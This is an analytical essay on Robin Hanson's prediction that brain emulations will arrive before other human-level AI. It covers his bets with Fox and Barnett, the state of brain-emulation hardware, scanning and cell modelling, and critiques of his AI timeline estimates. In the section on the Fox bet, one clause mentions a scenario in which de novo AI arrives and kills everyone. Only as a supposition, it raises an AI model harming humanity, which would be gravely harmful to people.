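# Robin Hanson's case that brain emulations will arrive before other human-level AI

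## What did Hanson predict, and what would prove him right or wrong?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since at least 1994 that the first cheap machines able to do nearly all human work will be copies of human minds. He calls these copies brain emulations, or "ems". An em is software that reproduces the signal processing of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Other writers call it an upload or a whole brain emulation. The alternative is de novo AI, which engineers build without copying a particular brain. Hanson expected de novo AI to reach the human level much later, and he bet money on that prediction.

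### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson likes to explain ems by comparing them to old software. If a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer, one remedy, he told the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, is to watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new one based on that guess. Another is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one to the program, so the program can run unchanged. Whoever writes the emulator has to understand the old machine but not the program. In this analogy, the brain's cells are the machine and the mind is the program.

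*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes how to emulate a brain. Researchers pick some small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) that has few internal states and few ways of affecting its neighbours. They work out how the unit's state changes with the signals it receives. Then they take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and simulate them all together on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the simulation should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain. This requires cheap computers, detailed scans and a model for every type of brain cell, but no theory of how people think.

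An em counts as a success if it behaves like its original. Hanson granted that some people will doubt whether an em feels anything, but his forecast does not depend on the answer, since a successful em will act as if it feels. He expected most early attempts to fail because they would get some important detail wrong, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, and would go mad or attempt suicide. A partial simulation that cannot hold down a job would not count as the em he predicted.

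Hanson calls de novo AI "usual AI" and defines it broadly, as hand-coded algorithms including statistics. That definition covers deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, because deep learning is a statistical method that fits the numerical settings of a large artificial network to data. Hanson therefore cannot treat it as a third possibility that his forecast left open. If deep learning reaches the human level before anyone has a working em, he was wrong about the order.

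### From a conditional to a forecast

In his 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks there is. If so, he reasoned, computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence, and during that gap somebody might port a brain to a computer instead. He called the scenario "rather likely". He based the supposition on his impression from nine years of AI research, and noted in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed.

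He also described in economic terms a world without human-level AI. In such a world, computers may beat people at many particular tasks and make the people who use them many times more productive, but a substantial cut in human labour still substantially cuts output. Hanson had in mind a standard model in which output is a product of powers of labour and capital, such as Y = L^a × K^b. If a is 0.6, for example, halving L while K stays fixed lowers output by about a third. The model also treats a person's satisfaction as a product of powers of consumption and leisure. People who live on wages alone then work the same share of their time however rich they become, because a higher wage raises their income and the pay they lose by taking an hour off in the same proportion. If they also receive income without working, they take more leisure. Hanson compared owning loyal human-level AIs to owning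 a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any point in working.

Hanson (2016) mostly dropped the "if" in *The Age of Em*, revised in 2018. He counted three human eras so far (foraging, farming and industry) and wrote that the next was likely to come from ems, "sometime in the next century or so". His method was still conditional, since he assumed that ems are cheap and then applied standard economics, physics and social science to work out what their world would be like. When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson replied that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book, and that this one met the standard. That is a fair reason to study the scenario, but it doesn't support his forecast that ems are likely to bring the next era, which implies a probability well above one percent.

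### Whether, in what order, and for how long

Three claims are bundled together in the forecast, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

In 1994, Hanson argued on general grounds that brain emulation is feasible. He reasoned that because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances, a workable model of the brain's units should exist, even if it is hard to find. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important part in the brain. That would undermine Hanson's argument if true, but Hanson thought it extremely unlikely. Neither slow progress on emulation nor the arrival of another kind of AI would refute the claim that emulation is feasible.

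Hanson has said that the order of arrival matters more to his prediction than the date. He offered "roughly a century" because people kept asking for a date. His premise would still hold if ems took many centuries, provided they came before human-level de novo AI and before any other social upheaval as large. Human-level de novo AI arriving first would prove him wrong. He expects ems to come first because he estimates, from past rates of progress, that de novo AI will take centuries to reach human level.

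A common objection accepts that ems will come first but holds that they, or the people who study them, will produce human-level de novo AI within hours, ending the age of em almost immediately. Hanson replies with a rough calculation. If de novo AI is three centuries away at past rates, and the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, then it is twenty doublings away. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles monthly would complete them in ten months. That is a short time for humans, but ems can run much faster, fast enough in his view to fit a working life of a century or more into each doubling. Ten doublings would then contain at least a thousand years of em experience. Even if access to ems doubled the pace of AI research relative to everything else, five doublings would remain.

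This calculation depends on the figure of three centuries. If ems arrived when de novo AI was fifteen years off at today's pace, only one doubling would remain, and the age of em would last a month. In the book, Hanson tied the era's length to how far de novo AI had come when ems appeared, and he judged that it would be less than halfway to human-level abilities. This part of the forecast can fail early, because it is wrong if de novo AI passes the halfway mark while ems are still out of reach, whichever kind of machine reaches the human level first.

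### The bet with Joshua Fox

In August 2013 Hanson bet Joshua Fox on whether brain emulations ("ems") or other human-level AI would arrive first. Fox is a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The year is inferred from Fox's announcement in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, which mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as a forthcoming book. Fox called the question "ems vs. de novo AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

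Hanson posted the terms on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. The bet is judged when non-biological general intelligence at or above the human level controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. Computing power is measured in gate operations per second, a gate being the elementary switch of a digital circuit, and human brains count at their equivalent in gates. If machine minds derived from emulations then control more of the machine share than other machine minds do, Fox pays Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in a stock index fund at the time of the bet. If the other kind controls more, Hanson pays Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms make little sense by then, for instance if nobody can tell whether the machines are general or whether they are emulation-based, though both men agreed to accept modest ambiguity.

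The bet would be settled late, because machines must first overtake humanity in total computing power. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model running at normal speed would need about 10^15 instructions per second. At that rate, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10^24, not counting the computers that people control. Even a thousand human-level systems in a laboratory would not settle the bet, so it does not quite test which kind of machine comes first. Ems might appear first, stay few and expensive, and lose the lead to de novo AI before machines overtook humanity. Fox would then collect, although Hanson had been right about the order. If ems led at the threshold and vanished a week later, Hanson would collect even though the em era had been too brief to matter. If neither kind of machine ever overtakes humanity, neither man will collect.

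Even odds suggest that Hanson put his own chances at about half or better, but they are only a rough measure of his belief. Fox pointed out that such bets may fall due after human extinction, in a utopia where money is pointless, or after someone has copied the bettors thousands of times. Someone who is sure that de novo AI will come first and kill everyone has no reason to take Fox's side at any odds. Hanson thought the main benefit was getting more people to bet, so that a market price could emerge, and he invited readers to name their odds.

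### AI that learns from people

A few days after the announcement, the two men clarified how to decide whether a machine mind derives from emulations. It does if it is closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain than to general algorithms of the sort AI journals were publishing at the time.

Large language models make this harder than it looked in 2013. Their training method is a general algorithm, which puts them at Fox's end, but they owe much of what they can do to the enormous body of human writing they learn from. The bet has no intermediate category, but other taxonomies do. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, places a class of AI based loosely on the principles of the human brain between de novo AI and whole brain emulation, and one could argue that artificial neural networks belong there.

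The stronger argument for Hanson's side comes from his reasons for betting. He compared the mind to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have adapted to their surroundings in so much detail that redesigning them from scratch makes little sense. The world economy has also adapted to the details of human minds. He therefore expected any new kind of mind that could inherit all this detail to have a strong advantage. A model trained on human text inherits much of it without a brain scan, so one could say that Hanson was right about the value of inheriting the detail but wrong that it required emulation.

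That would not win Hanson the bet. No language model reproduces the cell connections of anyone's brain, and the text it learns from is a record of brains' output. In the comparison Hanson gave Horgan, training on text is like rewriting the old program by watching it run and building something that behaves like it, with statistics in place of guesswork. If systems of this kind are in the lead when the bet is decided, Fox should win. A network fitted to detailed recordings from inside one person's brain would be much harder to judge, and the void clause might apply.

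### The bet with Matthew Barnett

Hanson's later bet, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, uses economic measures instead of computing power. The bet will be settled when labour participation in the United States, now roughly six adults in ten, falls below 10 percent. The outcome depends on whether em-like AI or other AI then contributes more to gross domestic product.

This is closer to what Hanson meant in 1994, when he defined the absence of human-level AI by the continuing need for human labour. Statisticians also already publish participation figures, whereas nobody counts gate operations by type of mind. Dividing GDP between two kinds of AI would be harder, especially where both work in the same firm, and deciding what counts as "em-like" takes as much judgement as applying the Fox spectrum. Hanson could beat Fox and still lose to Barnett. Emulating a brain cell by cell may take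 far more computation than doing the same job with software written for it, so ems might use most of the machines' computing power while de novo AI produced most of the output. Neither result would show whether ems are possible, or how long their era would last.

Barnett posted the bet as a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts. In October 2024, the 71 forecasters on the page, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, collectively gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. That figure reflects the opinions of people who choose to forecast such things, and they also had to guess how a judge would read the terms. Still, 3 percent means odds of about 32 to 1 against, and in 2013 Hanson had taken his side of a similar question at even odds.

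## How did he expect brain emulation to become possible, and how near is it in 2026?

Hanson can win either bet only if somebody builds ems, which depends on computers, brain scans and cell models. He told Horgan that all three still fell short but would probably be ready within about a century. An article on his book in Diplomatic Courier lists the requirements for each. Computers have to become cheaper, faster and more parallel. The scan has to capture the connections and chemistry of an individual brain. Each cell model has to describe how a type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

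Brain emulation would not require a theory of memory or reasoning, just as a programmer can write an emulator without understanding the old program it runs. Scientists would have to work out the cell models only once, because everyone's neurons follow much the same rules. The scan would supply the differences between people.

An em needs all three technologies, so "roughly a century" is an estimate of when the slowest of them will be ready. Very fast computers would not bring the date forward if the cell models stalled.

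### Computers

In 1994 Hanson assumed that an em would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He wanted to work out how small an em's body could be, not to estimate the requirement carefully. He calculated that an em 7 millimetres tall, with a brain made of molecular-scale mechanical computers, could run on 16 watts and think and move about 260 times faster than a person.

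The first detailed engineering study was *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail an emulation has to include, and from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits of storage. Hanson assumes a speed at the very bottom of the speed range and less memory than the lowest storage estimate. The highest speed estimate is about fifty doublings above the lowest, so if computing power doubled every two years, uncertainty about the necessary detail could by itself shift the arrival date by a century.

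Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and still called the hardware requirement radically uncertain. They defined two reference models whose demands could be compared with real machines. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five electrically distinct compartments, and each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) briefly strengthens or weakens depending on recent use. The computer updates the whole model every 0.1 milliseconds. At about eight operations per synapse per update, emulating a brain with 170 trillion synapses takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 14,000 times Hanson's figure. The neurons add about 2 percent.

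Machines of that power already exist in theory. Zanichelli and colleagues put the peak speed of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that the company xAI built to train AI, at over 10^20 operations per second. But most of that speed comes from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and the calculations in brain simulation are sparse and irregular. The detailed model would need about 200,000 H100s if it ran on the chips' general-purpose circuits.

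Memory is a harder limit. If each synapse requires four 32-bit numbers, the whole brain requires 2.7 petabytes. A program that reads all of it 10,000 times a second must move 27 exabytes per second, which would take the memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s. Programmers can avoid most of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, since a typical neuron fires just a few times a second. But the machine must still hold every synapse in fast memory, which takes about 34,000 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

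Hanson's scenario also requires ems to be cheap enough to displace people from almost all jobs. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an em on 34,000 chips costs $68,000 for an hour of thought at ordinary human speed. That price would have to halve ten or eleven times to match a worker paid $50 an hour. For a rough sense of the pace of progress, Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer two decades later, which has about 540 times as much memory. If the price of running an em fell as fast as memory grew, it would reach $50 an hour in a little over twenty years. A century looks like more than enough time to meet this requirement, unless ems need far more detail than the five-compartment model.

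The great speed of Hanson's ems is more doubtful. To live a century during each monthly doubling of the economy, an em must run about 1,200 times faster than a person, which leaves 83 billionths of a second to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation. Light travels only 25 metres in that time, so chips spread across a warehouse could not synchronise at every step. Engineers could relax the timing somewhat, because signals between distant neurons take milliseconds anyway, but very fast ems would still need the kind of hardware Hanson's calculation assumed, which is much more compact than today's.

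The largest simulations so far are slow as well as simplified. A Chinese team simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team inferred the connections from coarse medical scans, so the simulation is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce any person's actual wiring.

### Scans

Nobody can scan a living brain in enough detail to emulate it, so technicians first have to preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it up, which destroys it. Hanson expected some people to agree to this anyway. In the standard method, electron microscopy, technicians cut slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with a beam of electrons. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

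The best machines scan with 91 beams at once and in practice record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that at the higher rate, twenty machines running day and night would take roughly four years to image a mouse brain, or about 80 microscope-years. Nobody has done this. A human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging it would take some 190,000 microscope-years.

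If each machine lasted five years, the job would take 38,000 of them. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to buy and about as much again to maintain, so the total would be between $38 billion and $760 billion. Running one can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour today, and at those rates the total would exceed a trillion dollars.

Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, revealing details that were too small for an ordinary light microscope. One team enlarged mouse cortex sixteenfold this way, resolved features about 20 nanometres across, and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, which is slower than electron microscopy, but the team used a standard microscope that was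 not optimised for speed. Another group has built a light microscope that records voxels 56 times faster, though at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. No one has yet combined that speed with the finer resolution, but doing so would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. The faster instrument costs $175,000 to $250,000, so enough of them to finish in a year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

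The cheaper method also comes closer to what Hanson asked for. Electron microscopy shows shapes but little chemistry. Technicians can stain expanded tissue to show which receptors a synapse has, and sometimes where neurons are joined electrically, though each extra round of staining and imaging adds time and cost.

Correcting errors in the traced neurons has been the worst bottleneck. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that pace, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. AI is quickly reducing the time needed, and one system described by Zanichelli and colleagues increased correction throughput 84-fold on good images. Storage looks more manageable. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a sizeable fraction of the world's digital storage,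 but existing compression methods can reduce that to about 20 exabytes.

The main obstacles to scaling today's methods up to a human brain scan are money and manufacturing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the present pace is weak evidence of what a large programme could do.

### Cell models

Neuroscientists have had good equations for the electrical behaviour of a neuron since the 1950s. They can predict fairly well what a cell will do over the next few milliseconds if they know its properties and its input. Over longer periods, the neuron and its synapses change.

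Both reference models in the 2025 report leave out lasting changes in the strength of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an emulation built this way could not form new memories. It might respond sensibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not hold down a job, so it would not meet Hanson's standard for an em.

Adding the missing rules to a simulation would be easy if anyone knew them. Under one well-known candidate, a synapse gets stronger when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. The simple form of this rule fails to predict how synapses change when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate rules fit more of the laboratory results, but those results come from artificial patterns of stimulation, and nobody knows how well the rules describe a brain during normal activity.

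The rules are hard to find because the changes take hours or days and involve long chains of molecular reactions inside the cell. Ideally, a researcher would examine the same synapse in full detail before and after a change, but the methods that show this detail destroy the tissue, so each sample shows only one moment. Researchers can instead grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and take them apart at different times. At $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows whether an emulation needs closer to a million measurements or a hundred million.

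Small errors could matter a great deal. Sleep loss, hormones and common sedatives all affect how people form memories by altering this molecular machinery. An em with slightly wrong rules might wake up as a recognisable person and then gradually change over the following weeks, like a patient on the wrong medication. Hanson expected failures of this kind, predicting that early attempts would go mad. He argues that a workable model must exist because the brain's parts are finite and local. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't show how long it will take to find one.

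### Worms, flies and mice

A brain can be hard to emulate even with its wiring diagram. Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, but forty years later there is still no faithful emulation. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues review, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in a virtual body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical source, but it does not learn. Emulation is difficult partly because neurons also influence each other through chemicals that drift outside the synapses. Researchers who stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs, found that signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict.

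The fruit fly gives Hanson better support. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of the adult fly brain from its connectome, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They treated all the neurons as simple identical units and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model matched 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, which is striking for a method that requires so little understanding of what the circuits are for. However, the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, its synapses never change, and the team tested it on circuits that biologists already knew well.

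In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, in which Shiu holds equity, connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the system covers more than 125,000 neurons and produces several behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more cautiously than that headline, as a work in progress and a first step towards showing how an emulated brain could control a body.

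A June 2026 study in *Nature* also improved the maps by tracing the fly's whole nervous system and its links to the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, the study challenges the idea that behaviour is under central control, because local circuits handle much of it. If the same is true of people to any great extent, a scan of the brain alone will miss part of what an em needs to move well. Hanson thought that very crude eyes and fingers would be enough for an em to write novels or do mathematics, and this finding does not contradict him.

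Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a complete connectome of the male fruit fly and an early dataset that records both activity and wiring in the same young zebrafish. The zebrafish data may prove more useful for emulation than another wiring map. No known technique can record every neuron in a brain as large as a human's, so to emulate one, researchers will have to infer how its cells behave from how they look. They can learn to do that only from animals in which they have measured both.

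Work on the mouse is much less advanced. By the time of the 2025 report, the largest piece researchers had densely reconstructed was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people had corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of its 120,000 neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to trigger large investments in a human one, and they estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and billions of dollars.

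### The bird and the aeroplane

A common objection is that this research will lead to brain-like AI before it leads to ems. The builders of the first aeroplanes learned from birds that a curved wing gives lift, but they didn't copy the feathers or the flapping. Likewise, neuroscientists may discover a few principles that make brains intelligent long before they can model every type of cell. Engineers could then build those principles into a machine that doesn't copy any person's brain. On this view, progress towards ems makes it more likely that brain-like AI will arrive first.

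Hanson argues that people learn little from tangled code, even when they can run it. His 1994 essay compares the brain to such code because evolution mostly left old, complex systems alone and wrapped new modules around them. Software that grows this way becomes so full of special cases and hidden dependencies that a programmer can move it to a new computer and still have no idea how to write a better version. If the brain is similar, good models of its cells will make emulation possible without revealing any principles worth reusing in other AI.

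The worm partly supports him, since biologists have had its full wiring diagram for decades and still can't explain most of what it does. But the objection requires only that engineers borrow a few useful ideas from the brain, and they borrowed the most important one long ago. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of highly simplified neurons, and the artificial networks behind today's AI descend from that work. Most of the later advances, including the standard training method, came from mathematics and engineering. Hanson was probably right that detailed brain research would teach AI engineers little, but the progress they have made without it still counts against his forecast.

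### Emulation after human-level AI

If human-level AI arrives first, it could speed up the work on ems by correcting errors in the neuron tracings, designing better experiments and writing faster simulations. Some steps would still take just as long, no matter how much AI was available.

Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change. Preparing a piece of tissue for expansion microscopy takes several days, and a whole brain would take weeks even with unlimited equipment. The developers would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first, because a human scan that missed an important molecule would destroy the brain for nothing. Then they would have to manufacture thousands of microscopes and scan the human brain. They could not do all of this at once, since the mouse test depends on the first cell models and the human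 scan depends on the mouse test.

If every step worked on the first attempt and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment to scan in parallel, the programme might take six months. More realistically, it would take a year or longer, and longer still if the developers wanted to emulate a monkey before a person or check that an em stays sane for months.

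## Why did he expect other AI to take centuries, and how has that estimate fared?

At the present pace, brain emulation is at least decades away, so Hanson's prediction that it will arrive first holds only if other human-level AI takes even longer. He thought it would, based on an argument about how much work it takes to rebuild a complicated thing from scratch and on guesses he collected from AI researchers between 2012 and 2017.

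### The cost of starting again

When he announced the bet with Fox, Hanson said his reasoning rested mainly on "the huge costs to create new complex adapted systems from scratch". Legal codes were one of the systems he compared to minds. A country's commercial law contains thousands of rules, and many exist because of a fraud or dispute that nobody now remembers. Courts, contracts and accountants have adjusted to those rules. A committee that wrote a cleaner code from first principles would have to rediscover the reasons for the old rules, often by running into the same problems again, so countries amend their laws and very rarely start over. Hanson expected designing a substitute for the human mind to be slow for the same reason.

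Hanson's estimate rests on his view that minds are like other toolkits. In a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most of a toolkit's value lies in its many specific tools and little in the few general ones. If intelligence came down to ten deep ideas, a good laboratory might find the last few quickly, but people would have to gather a hundred thousand small ones piece by piece. As evidence, he cited locomotives, whose best speeds since about 1800 rose mostly in small steps, and academic citations, where the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total in every field. He said that examples of big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

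### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson worked in AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and compared the talks with what he remembered. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences true and 7.9 percent relevant to the main event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years his part of the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

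Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance that had separated it from human level at the start of that period. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it back then, since anyone can find great progress by redefining a field around whatever worked.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* tabulates the answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10 percent for knowledge representation, and Margaret Boden 5 percent for no particular subfield. Some answers were much higher or lower. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (such as drawing up a timetable) had passed human level twenty years earlier. Wendy Hall said about 1 percent or less for computer-assisted training, Aaron Dollar less than 1 percent for robotic grasping,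 and Thore Husfeldt less than half a percent for explanations that people can understand.

Hanson converted such estimates of fractional progress into timelines by dividing twenty years by the fraction, so 10 percent gives 200 years for the whole distance and 5 percent gives 400. In *The Age of Em* he concluded that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer because it requires human-level ability in most subfields.

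Natural language processing has advanced much faster than the method predicted from Claire Cardie's answer. In 2013 she said that the field had come 20 percent of the way to human level in twenty years. At that rate, one percentage point a year from 1993, it would be a third of the way there in 2026 and reach human level in 2093. In 1993, people understood language processing to mean translating, summarising, answering questions about a text and holding a conversation. Language models now do these things about as well as educated people, and much faster. Even if they reached that level only in 2026, the remaining 80 percent took thirteen years instead of eighty.

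The most pessimistic answers fared worse. Extrapolated linearly, Hall's implies about two thousand years for computer-assisted training, and Husfeldt's more than four thousand for understandable explanation. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steve Strogatz, who said in October 2026 that he has AI tutor him on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow outside his expertise, and "it's so good". The same kind of model translates, explains and tutors. Hanson's arithmetic projected each subfield separately, but one method then advanced many of them at once. That looks a lot like the big innovation he had asked for. Robotic grasping, which depends on touch and hardware, is a better candidate for slow, separate progress.

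### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same division to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, using 107 answers. It assumed that progress continues at the average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|
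| Hanson's informal survey, about 15 people | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016 survey, narrow subfields | 44 | 2064 |

Hanson suggested splitting the responses by experience because he had questioned only people with twenty years in the field. Experience explains part of the gap, though only eight people in the 2016 survey had that much. Newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. Or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case veterans report a lower average rate because they include earlier, slower years.

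Hanson's own notes favour the second explanation. David Kelley told him in 2015 that big data analysis had sped up only in the previous two or three years. In 2016 Henry Kautz said the same about language over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault said it about robotics. Deep learning took over much of AI during those years. Four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who commented on the pace said it was rising, as did 67 percent of respondents in the 2016 survey. A straight-line extrapolation does not account for these reports of acceleration.

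Hanson defended his method to AI Impacts in 2019. Researchers asked directly when human-level AI will come tend to say forty or fifty years, but when asked when most people will lose their jobs, they give answers about twice as long. He thought this showed that people forget the messy details when they think about something distant and abstract, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on one problem remembers the obstacles. This is a decent reason to distrust direct forecasts. In the 2016 survey, though, the direct question and the extrapolation both gave a median of 2056, so the gap seems to come more from who answered than from how they were asked. Hanson also said that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and people stay similar, but the tools had already changed by 2019.

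Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed other ways to reconcile the two kinds of answer. Hanson collected his answers in conversation, and they agreed with his own view, so he may have led people to agree with him. Researchers might also expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce the full range of human skills without the rest having to catch up. That possibility now looks the most important on the list.

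### A training run of 10^76 operations

Mark Xu, working from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected to Hanson's linear extrapolation. Hanson's estimate describes progress "at past rates", but the computing power available to AI researchers was growing enormously then, perhaps a thousandfold in twenty years. Researchers made the 5 or 10 percent progress with that thousandfold increase. Anyone who extends that trend by 372 years is assuming that computers keep improving too.

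Xu worked out what this implies:

1. If the world economy grows 3.5 percent a year for 372 years, the money available for the largest training run grows by a factor of about 10^5.
2. The price of a computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. After 372 years of that, each dollar buys 10^48 times as much.
3. Multiplied together, these give 10^53 times more computing than the largest training run of the day.
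4. GPT-3, then the leading language model, took about 10^23 operations to train. The run that finally reaches human level would therefore take 10^76.

The result is absurd because it is vastly more computation than evolution used to produce human beings by blind trial and error, and more than ordinary computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. So the estimate of 5 or 10 percent per twenty years cannot hold all the way to human-level AI. Each further multiplication of computing power has to cover more of the distance than the last one did.

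Savings grow the same way. A dollar that earns 10 percent a year takes about 217 years to become one billion dollars and about 241 to become ten billion. A saver with one billion who multiplied those 217 years by ten would expect reaching ten billion to take more than two thousand years in total, when only 24 more are needed. Xu's biological example is the chimpanzee. Most people would say a chimpanzee-level AI was well under 90 percent of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of the time evolution has been running.

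Hanson can't easily avoid this problem by denying that computing is the bottleneck. That position is consistent: if nobody knows how to design a mind, an infinitely fast computer won't help, and 10^76 is merely what computers would be able to do by the time somebody worked it out. But he has argued elsewhere that researchers find better algorithms largely because better hardware lets them try ideas that used to need too much computing. His estimate of how long the em era would last also counts the remaining AI research in doublings of the economy, not in years.

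The argument is also weaker against the milder estimates. The 142-year figure from the experienced researchers implies about 10^43 operations, which is extremely high but roughly on the scale of the total computation performed by evolution.

Language models have already passed the endpoint Cardie used, with far fewer operations than Hanson's figure of 10^76. At peak speed, the Colossus cluster would perform about 10^27 operations in four months. Even a training run a thousand times larger would fall short of Hanson's figure by 46 orders of magnitude.

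### Inheriting the detail from text

Hanson's argument about rebuilding has held up better than the survey, but it no longer favours ems as clearly as he thought, because language models also inherit much human detail. He allowed for this in his post, writing that besides adapting the old system, people can create "new frameworks to allow the transfer of most detail from old systems". Developers train a language model to predict the next word of human writing, and a model that can predict the next clause of a contract has absorbed something of contract law without anyone having to rediscover why the clause was there.

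Some writers have described language models as emulators of human output, rather than of human brains, and concluded that such models would naturally reach roughly human ability and not go far beyond it. A mathematical result from 2026 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, so the proof could not have been copied from an existing text. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

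Hanson also favors brains because of how programmers build software. They assemble it from separate modules, which lets them work quickly but makes the software decay sooner as changes pile up. He thinks the brain is far better integrated, and that ordinary software would need unrealistic investment to match the brain at what it does best. This fits hand-written programs fairly well, but it applies less obviously to neural networks, because training adjusts a network's settings together and no programmer divides its knowledge into parts.

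Text does leave out some of what people know. They seldom write down how they judge whether a supplier is lying or when to drop a failing project, but an em would have those habits because it copies the whole person. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing struggle to run a business alongside its breakthrough in mathematics. We would expect roughly this pattern if writing conveys some human skills much better than others. But a forecast of centuries would be right only if AI kept lagging in the poorly conveyed skills for a very long time.

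### Hanson's later dates, and a lost bet

In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He said the AI boom of that time resembled earlier ones, in which people had also pointed to astonishing demonstrations. He thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was impressive but in line with seventy years of uneven progress.

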